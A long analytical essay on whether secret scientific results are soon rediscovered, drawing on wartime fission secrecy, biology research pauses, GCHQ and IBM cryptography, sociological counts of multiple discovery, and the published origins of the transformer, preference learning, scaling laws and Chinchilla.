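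Readers could also use published methods to work out an unpublished answer. Before writing the secret British memorandum, Peierls had published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. He had wondered whether to publish it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian David Holloway explains that two Soviet physicists used that paper to estimate a critical mass of ten kilograms. Their result went unpublished because of the war.

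People in other countries eventually worked out every idea that the Americans and British withheld, but each programme missed something. Ord reports that the Germans never realised how good a moderator graphite was, and the evidence suggests that they never considered the fast-neutron bomb, the only kind of uranium bomb that works. The Soviets considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which don't work with natural uranium, until they learned of their mistake through spies in 1943. The Americans overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. This pattern fits Bostrom's model of several necessary ideas, because each idea was fairly easy for somebody to find but it was rare for one programme to have them all.

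### Did the graphite secret delay Germany?

Withholding Fermi's graphite measurement is the usual example of nuclear secrecy that worked. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption and got a figure that seemed to rule it out. Germany turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never had enough of it. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have looked for a mistake. Weart wrote that this might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

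Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany gave up on graphite mainly because it could not make it pure enough. Their case rests on figures for how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express absorption as an area, as if each nucleus were a target, and measure it in a unit called the *barn*. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a German physicist, had calculated that a reactor could work if the figure for carbon was no higher than 7.8 thousandths of a barn.

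Both sides let neutrons spread through a block of graphite, measured how far they got, and applied the formula σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²). Here σₐ is the absorption figure, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, σₛ measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and *L* is the distance the neutrons spread. Both sides used a value of about 4 barns for σₛ when it should have been 4.93, so their absorption figures were about a fifth too high.

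| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, which Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, made from unusually pure Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, which American firms purified for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Pure carbon comes to about 3.2. The rest is due to impurities, chiefly boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and which manufacturers could not just burn off. Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi tested. Even the Speer graphite fell just short when Fermi tried it in May 1942, since each fission led on average to only 0.995 more, and a chain reaction needs at least one to sustain itself. The Americans then gave graphite the highest priority in war production, commandeered the largest manufacturer and made 250 tons of better graphite. Germany had lost its supply of American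 petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry desperately needed coke of any kind.

In a February 1942 report, the German army acknowledged that Bothe's sample had contained boron and that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than he had measured. It rejected graphite anyway, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The army therefore already suspected much of what it would have learned from Fermi's figure, which is the best evidence that the secret mattered less than Weart thought.

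Publication would have given the Germans that clue much earlier, though. If Fermi's figure of 3.0 had been published in the spring of 1940, Bothe could have read it about nine months before he made his own measurement. The figure was close to the truth, probably because of errors in Fermi's experiment, and it matched the German physicist Werner Heisenberg's prediction. After the war, a former director of the Siemens factory told Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes if anyone had asked. But Germany would have needed hundreds of tons, far more than a laboratory sample, and it's hard to see where it would have found the coke during the war.

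Publishing a result also does not guarantee that a rival reads it. The Soviet paper on graphite appeared in the *Physical Review*, but according to Ord, the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. Grace similarly concluded that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have made much difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

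### What the silence gave away

Foreign physicists could also detect secret work from the lack of publications. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) recounts that Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap.

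Flerov's letter may not have achieved much. A participant in the Soviet project thought only that it might have played some role, and Stalin ordered work to begin in September 1942 after receiving intelligence about foreign projects. But Flerov's inference was correct, and he needed no resources to make it. It gave him the kind of knowledge behind the demonstration effect, in which rivals speed up because they know something can be done, or at least that serious people think it can.

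The Americans gave away a more specific secret in 1945, when they published an official account of the bomb project. The first release contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut a reactor down. They had meant to keep this problem secret, so they cut the sentence from the second release. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the cut how important the problem was.

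### Biology: pausing work instead of hiding it

Biologists have tended to restrict experiments rather than publication. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, an American biochemist, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most hazardous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, turned this approach into rules for the research it paid for.

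The scientists paused the experiments but did not withhold results. The basic method was already public, and journalists attended the conference. The scientists were mainly worried about accidents in their own laboratories, which a pause prevents whether or not anyone has read the papers. A pause would not have reassured Szilard, who feared what a hostile government would do with the knowledge.

In 2011 a Dutch laboratory and an American one submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on changes that could let bird flu spread between mammals. That December, a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers while officials argued. In January 2012 the researchers announced a pause in their experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

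By then it was late to keep anything secret, because one of the teams had described its results at a conference the previous September and other researchers knew that it could be done. Nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the health officials and scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the panel reconsidered revised versions of the papers and supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The papers appeared in May and June. The dispute had delayed them by some months, and it involved only two laboratories and two cooperative journals.

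Biologists acted much earlier over *mirror bacteria*. The large molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, warned of this in *Science*. They called on researchers not to create such organisms and on funders not to pay for the work. They thought the capability was probably at least a decade away.

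They published their reasons, along with a technical report of about 300 pages, to persuade others to give up the goal. In 2025 scientists and policy specialists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where restrictions should begin, since individual mirror-image molecules may make useful medicines and pose no such danger. The restraint remained largely voluntary. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* named mirror life among the threats it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that the world had no agreed plan for dealing with it.

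### What made early closure possible

Having only a few groups to persuade helps, but in 1939 one laboratory's refusal was enough to end the plan. Agreement about the danger made more of a difference. Fermi and Joliot-Curie thought a bomb was a remote possibility in 1939, and Szilard had much more success with the same arguments after the fall of France. People who might have built mirror bacteria came to believe that nobody should. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, and the companies that employ them compete for customers.

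Breit's system also depended on nearly every important American physics paper passing through one editor's office. A committee could therefore stop a paper even when its authors had failed to see the significance of their own work, as McMillan and Abelson had. AI researchers post their papers online themselves. A lab can review what its own staff publish, but no editor can stop its rivals from publishing.

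The timing of the fission closure would be the hardest part for AI research to reproduce. Physicists closed fission research about a year and a half after fission was discovered and five years before the first bomb. According to Ord, the American programme had spent about $15 million of an eventual $1.83 billion by late 1942. Scientific research made up only around 8% of the cost, and most of the money went on building and running enormous factories. A rival who had read every withheld paper would still have needed the factories, which gave the Americans a lead that secrecy about ideas alone could not have. The leading AI companies are already building their equivalent of those factories, and if the forecasts of late 2026 are right, a field that closed now would have one to three years left instead of five.

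## How soon does someone else find a result that is kept secret?

Physicists abroad worked out every idea about fission that the Americans and British withheld in 1940, mostly within about a year. But several countries were studying the same few questions during a war. *Independent rediscovery*, in which a second group reaches a result without access to the first group's work, can take much longer. Some of the best-dated examples come from cryptography, because a British intelligence agency and an American company eventually revealed what their staff had found and when.

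Most scientists want to publish first, because their work gains value by spreading. James Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptography is different, because a code is worth most when adversaries know as little as possible about it. Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own.

### Public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which a courier might have to carry between them. In January 1970 Ellis argued in an internal report that they could do without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. The recipient would give out a key that anyone could use to encode a message, and keep secret the information needed to decode it. This is now called public-key encryption, and it protects most traffic on the internet. Ellis proved only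 that it was possible. His own scheme relied on large tables and was impractical, as the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found a practical scheme in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out only the product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily reverse this, but an eavesdropper would have to work out the primes from *N*, and nobody knew a fast way to do that. In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen.

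GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, two decades after others had published all three ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a key-agreement method that matches Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's scheme.

Some later accounts give different dates. Schneier put Ellis's paper in 1960, and *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile by American government historians, places all the GCHQ work in 1973. GCHQ's internal papers are better evidence. One of them, Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, cites Ellis's report of January 1970 and Cocks's of November 1973. Diffie had the most to lose from GCHQ's claim, but according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers* he accepted that its staff had made the same invention in parallel.

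### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its computers. IBM's work became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the message with part of a secret key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables.

An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message through the cipher for long, but can learn more by comparing two messages that differ in a known way, a method called *differential cryptanalysis*. Both messages are mixed with the same key, so the key cancels out in the comparison: (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ marks the positions at which two strings of bits differ. The cipher's lookup tables turn some differences into others more often than chance would. By following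 the most likely differences through the rounds for a huge number of message pairs, the attacker can work out the key.

IBM's designers knew the method by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. One of them, Coppersmith, revealed this twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explains that the government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, IBM decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack. The attack worked against many other codes, and disclosing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Many people wrongly suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES.

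The first signs of public rediscovery came in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a Japanese code. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on the method that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir reported that they could break eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. They later estimated that to break the full 16 rounds, an attacker would need the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

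| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical scheme using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Between 3 and 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Den Boer, Biham and Shamir, from 1988; Murphy published it in 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

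### Why the gaps differ

The number of outsiders working on the same question probably explains much of the difference. By the mid-1970s, companies were connecting their computers and needed to send confidential data to people they had never met, so researchers outside government had a practical reason to look for a better way to share keys. But few people outside the intelligence agencies knew how to attack a modern code, and universities were only beginning to train people who could.

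Publishing a question also brings in people who can answer it. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to a practical scheme, although Cocks found one in an evening once a colleague described the problem to him. GCHQ's secrecy had kept the question from most of the people who could have answered it, including most of those on its own side. After Diffie and Hellman published the same idea, outsiders found a practical scheme in about a year.

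The DES case shows that a finished product does not always reveal how its makers designed it. Anyone could study the lookup tables from 1977 onwards, and researchers recovered several of IBM's design rules from them, but the attack those rules were meant to resist only began to emerge 11 years later. IBM had made DES resistant to it, so anyone who tried the method on the full code would have had little success to encourage them. FEAL was much weaker, and two of the first public results were attacks on it.

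When outsiders finally found the method, several did so within about two years of one another. This doesn't fit Bostrom's model, in which each researcher has the same chance of finding an idea every year. The secret seems to have been safe until the field had enough trained people and a suitable target, after which others were likely to find it quickly. An organisation that has kept a secret for ten years therefore can't assume that it will last another ten.

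Outsiders may also find things that the secret-keepers missed. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, at Mitsubishi Electric, published an attack called linear cryptanalysis, which needs fewer messages to break DES. IBM's tables give little protection against it, so the designers probably didn't know about it.

### Counting simultaneous discoveries

Four cases from one field can't show what is typical. Sociologists have collected much longer lists of discoveries that more than one person made independently, nearly all of them from open science. The best-known early list is in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched histories of science and technology and found 148 cases, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They concluded that an invention becomes likely once the knowledge it depends on exists, regardless of who is alive to make it.

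Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), examined 264 cases of multiple discovery he had collected with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 2 had nine. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases but were spread over ten years or more in about a third, so the gaps in cryptography are not unusual.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's counts with what chance alone would produce. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples get several hands and many get none. Since the average is one hand per apple, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is close to e^(−1)/*k*!, which gives the right-hand column below.

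| Independent discoverers | Cases in Merton's collection | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 1 |

The model matches the data closely for two, three and four discoverers. If it also held for the top two rows, people would have made 632 of the 1,000 discoveries, and 368 of those, or 58%, would have had only one discoverer. But nobody has data for those rows, so this is a guess. The model also predicts far too few cases with five or more discoverers, which suggests that some ideas are much easier to find than others. A lab can't tell from a general average which kind of idea it is keeping secret.

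The lists also have a selection problem. Historians are more likely to remember discoverers who quarrelled, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. A secret discovery that nobody repeated can't appear on a list unless its owner reveals it, and owners have little reason to do so. IBM's designer explained the DES tables only after Biham and Shamir had published, and GCHQ waited until public-key encryption was in use worldwide. The known gaps are therefore probably shorter than the typical gap, because the longest-kept secrets are missing.

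Merton pointed to a bias in the opposite direction. Scientists often drop a project when they see that someone else has published the answer, so many discoveries with one recorded discoverer would have had a second if the first had not published. When a result is kept secret, rivals keep working until they find it too. Counts of multiple discoveries in open science may therefore understate the chance that someone else will find a secret result.

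Citation records can reveal simultaneous discoveries that historians have overlooked. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) trained a program to place 332,518 physics papers on a kind of map, according to how later papers cited them, directly or through other papers. Two papers that report the same discovery should be close together, because later physicists use them in the same way. The researchers tested this first on known cases, such as the particle that two American teams both announced on 11 November 1974, and found that the paired papers were each other's nearest neighbours.

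They then looked for nearest neighbours published in the same year and found 18,417 pairs. They checked by hand only the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries in a broad sense, but in 30 of the 64 the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The other 34 acknowledged an independent discovery by someone else.

Fewer than half of the papers the researchers checked involved independent discovery. That share is not the chance that a typical result has a second discoverer, because the program had already selected those papers for their resemblance to another paper. The search also can't measure how long rediscovery takes, since it excluded every pair that appeared in different years. It did find dozens of near-simultaneous discoveries among the most cited papers in one science.

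### The Nth Country Experiment

Everyone in these studies started from roughly what the first discoverer knew. A rival in AI may start from much more, because others have already published most of what it needs. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested that situation.

The laboratory, at Livermore in California, wanted to know whether a country with few resources could design a nuclear weapon from public information. In 1964 it gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined when one of them left. None of them had worked on weapons, and they could read only unclassified literature. They described in writing the tests they wanted to run, and weapons specialists calculated the results for them, so the team never had to build anything. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, the team had a design that the laboratory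 judged credible.

The experiment suggests that the remaining secrets gave little protection once so much of the physics was public. But it was easier than a real programme. The specialists' answers replaced test sites that a small country would not have had, and the physicists did not have to obtain the material for a weapon, which was by far the most expensive part of the original project. They also knew from the start that the task was possible. Their success is good evidence that a few capable people can fill the gaps in mostly public knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how soon a rival would have a working product.

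### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the United States ordered more than 11,000 patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. The orders stopped examination of the applications and barred the inventors from describing their work or applying abroad. Many of the inventions concerned radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

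In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross found that the secrecy orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also made it harder for companies to turn the hidden inventions into products, and reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri, in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, found a similar loss under the secrecy law that Congress passed in 1951, and it persisted after the orders ended.

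These results count against the idea that someone always publishes the same thing six months later. If other inventors had quickly found what the government hid, secrecy would have made little difference to later inventions. But both studies rely partly on how often later patents cite earlier ones. An engineer who reinvents a hidden device has no patent to cite, so citations may exaggerate the effect of secrecy. Patents also cover many narrow inventions that few people were looking for, whereas large teams are looking for the ideas that matter most in AI.

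The patent studies also show that the secrecy orders slowed American inventors along with everyone else, just as GCHQ's secrecy kept its own side from using public-key encryption widely.

### When a rumour is enough

AI could shorten all of these gaps, because a company can now set thousands of AI agents to work on a problem as soon as it hears that someone may have solved it. This happened in mathematics in September 2026.

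The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, had spent most of a year on related problems with the help of commercial AI models. On 15 August they solved a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. They delayed the announcement to check the proof and make it readable.

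On 1 September researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had a new internal model that far outperformed earlier ones, and they set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved another version of the Euler problem, so the company moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group with about 10,000 agents running at once proved that a flow can break down. A computer check of the proof took another 17 hours. Company representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

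The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes was wrong, but OpenAI learned this only after its own agents had solved the problem. The demonstration effect normally depends on a real result, but in this case a mistaken belief was enough to produce it.

On the day OpenAI announced the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that a mere rumour about somebody's research can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to solve the problem first. He thinks promising problems are now scarcer than the ability to solve them. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to stop telling one another what they are working on, and he fears that such secrecy would reverse centuries of open science.

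It is hard to say how much time the rumour saved. OpenAI was also responding to its new model's results, and might have tried the model on the same problems within weeks anyway. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach came from published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's products throughout. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before they released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. If that happened, OpenAI's discovery was not fully independent.

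Failed attempts are also missing from the record. Tao complains that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results, so outsiders can't tell how many rumours have set off expensive searches that found nothing. In this case, OpenAI reported solving only one of the Millennium problems it tried.

Software maintainers have met the same problem on a smaller scale, because they normally repair a security flaw in private and announce it once a fix is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (August 2026) describes fixing a flaw in a widely used piece of software. Within minutes of posting the proposed repair, he saw strangers testing his web server for that flaw. He then found that his AI agents could locate it when he told them only roughly what it was about. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, drew the parallel with mathematics and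 asked whether news of an unpublished solution might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

Proofs and software flaws suit this kind of search unusually well, because a computer can check an answer quickly. Checking a new way of training AI models takes longer. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the large test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A rumour would therefore probably save a rival less time in AI research than it did in mathematics. Even so, rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, without a paper explaining how to train them.

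For now, only a few organisations can act on a rumour at this scale. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) writes that such computation is entirely out of reach for most mathematicians, though he expects falling costs to change that. The leading AI labs can already afford it, so a lab that lets slip what it is working on helps its closest competitors most.

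## Which ideas behind today's AI were openly published?

Until about 2022, AI labs could usually learn about one another's methods by reading published papers. A company that set out in late 2022 to build a chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT could find nearly all the main ideas in print. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Baidu, a Chinese search company, had published them over the previous five years.

| Idea | Who published it | What they released |
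|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Google, June 2017 | Paper and code |
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | Paper, then code two months later |
| Scaling laws | Baidu, December 2017; OpenAI, January 2020 | Papers |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google, January 2022 | Paper, including the prompts |
| Instruction tuning with human feedback | OpenAI, early 2022 | Paper and paid access to the models, but no weights |
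| Balancing model size and data (Chinchilla) | DeepMind, March 2022 | Paper, but no weights |

A lab can't deliberately withhold a key insight unless someone there recognises its importance. Whether earlier secrecy was ever a real option therefore depends on how important the authors and their readers thought each idea was at the time.

### The transformer

In early 2017 most of the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. A computer can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so most of a modern chip's capacity for parallel work goes unused. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) replaced the running summary with direct comparisons between every word and every other word.

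For each word in the sentence "The animal slept because it was tired", the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To form a new description of "it", the network multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, which gives every word a relevance score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and blends the values in those proportions. If "animal" has a weight of 0.8, most of the new description comes from "animal". A chip can do this for the whole sentence at once by computing softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights.

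The transformer beat every earlier system at translating English into German. Training it took three and a half days on eight chips and used less than a third of the computation needed for the previous best system, a combination of several networks from Facebook. A university department could have afforded the training, and the code was free.

Vaswani and colleagues knew their design improved machine translation and suspected it had other uses. They tested it on English grammar, with good results, and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They wrote nothing about chatbots or general intelligence, and their readers did not foresee much more. The main machine-learning conference accepted their paper as one of 679 that year and gave its best-paper awards to three others.

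The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so anyone who tried it on a few chips would also have underrated it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, the most common recurrent network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. At 2017 levels of computation, the estimated gain was about 77-fold.

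*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in June 2017. Google, which published the paper, had the data centres, but OpenAI made the bolder bet on the design. In June 2018, OpenAI released GPT, a transformer trained to predict text. *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Big Technology's profile of the former OpenAI researcher who now runs Anthropic, reports that Google "mostly sat on" its discovery. That's a little harsh, because Google published BERT, an influential transformer for understanding text, in October 2018 and used it in its search engine a year later. But Google didn't open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By the end of 2023, all eight of the paper's authors had left Google.

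Bostrom expected the originator of an idea to have a head start. Google had one, and far more computing power than OpenAI, but still gained less from the paper than OpenAI did. OpenAI had people who expected text predictors to keep improving as they were made larger, and it had no search business to protect.

### Learning from human preferences

In the same month as the transformer paper, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

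The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability e^(*r*₁)/(e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)). A clip that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. When the predictions are wrong, the computer adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices better. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

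They saw this as safety research. An AI system that pursues a badly written goal may do harm, and human judgement can convey what the goal leaves out. In 2017 preference learning looked like a safety technique of the kind Bostrom wanted labs to share, because it seemed to reveal little else. But OpenAI soon applied the method to language, using human feedback to adjust GPT-2, the successor to GPT. The same approach later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

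A lab that withheld its capability research and published its safety research would therefore have released preference learning. It's harder to decide whether that would have been a mistake. Preference learning made language models far more useful, which drew money into the AI race, but it also gave every lab its main tool for getting models to refuse dangerous requests.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's errors shrink as its developers use more resources to train it. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for several tasks on larger and larger portions of a data set. The experiments would have taken about 50 years on a single graphics chip. For each task, error followed a power law over a wide range, meaning that every tenfold increase in data cut the error by the same percentage. Better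 network designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall any faster as the data grew.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% |

The researchers measured error differently across fields, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a reader deciding where to spend money on scale would have been unlikely to pick next-word prediction, the task behind today's language models. Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

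They saw that the general finding was important. They wrote that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and proposed larger data sets and more computation as a less risky way forward. They suggested that researchers test designs on small data sets and scale up the winners, and that chip makers use the curves to predict what faster hardware would be worth. One of them, Greg Diamos, later told Big Technology that the scaling laws were the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. But they did not predict that a program good enough at guessing the next word could write essays or software.

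Baidu made little use of its discovery. According to Big Technology, its AI team fell apart after turf battles and interference from powerful people in China. Two years passed before OpenAI turned the idea into a detailed plan for building language models, and it had learned about scaling from Dario Amodei as well as from the paper. Amodei had joined Baidu in late 2014 and noticed that speech recognition improved as he made the networks larger and trained them longer on more data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls thinking that this might be true only of speech recognition, and that the experts who doubted it were probably right. The results from the first GPT convinced him that language was the place to try it. By then he worked at OpenAI, so Baidu could not have kept the idea from OpenAI just by withholding the 2017 paper.

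With Amodei among their co-authors, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effects of model size, data and computation separately. For a model with enough data, they found:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076, where *N*c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

*N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about the largest in the study, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which means the typical probability of the right token is e^(−2.30), or about 10%. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, the loss is 1.60 and the probability is about 20%. Making the model 117 times larger therefore roughly doubles this probability.

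Each doubling in model size lowers the loss by only about 5%, but the scaling law was valuable because a lab could use it to estimate roughly how far the loss would fall before spending tens of millions of dollars on training. The law didn't predict which new abilities would come with a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the loss might fall smoothly even while what a model could do improved suddenly.

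The scaling-law researchers did recognise the importance of what they had found, writing that larger models would continue to perform better, and OpenAI was already acting on this. The company gave Amodei between 50% and 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, which it described in a May 2020 paper. Some colleagues thought he was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret. OpenAI still published the scaling laws, so a lab may publish a key insight even when it recognises its importance.

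By 2020 the idea would have been hard to keep secret. According to a footnote in the OpenAI paper, another group's paper with similar predictions appeared after OpenAI had finished its work. Some researchers also knew of Baidu's paper. Kaplan and colleagues cite it as perhaps the closest earlier work to their own, and *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which reports another line of research on the subject, names it as the most relevant.

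### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues also made an expensive mistake in OpenAI's paper by recommending too little text for larger models. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by using less text. They advised a lab with ten times the budget to make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Other labs did much the same. By early 2022, several had models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters, nearly all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

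Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, both should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the text. Chinchilla was much cheaper to run than Gopher and scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023, more than a year later, to score 63.4%.

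The earlier error came partly from how the OpenAI team scheduled training. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, which helps it settle. The team used the same schedule for every run, even when they wanted results for less text. A model's loss partway through a run was therefore worse than it would have been at the end of a run planned to be that short. The team also relied mostly on small models.

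Baidu researchers had reported in 2017 that data should grow faster than model size, and Kaplan and colleagues noted in a single sentence that their own result was the opposite. The Baidu team had looked for the best model for a given amount of data, not for a given computing budget, so their result didn't settle the question. It was still a reason to check, but no one published a correction until more than two years after the Kaplan paper.

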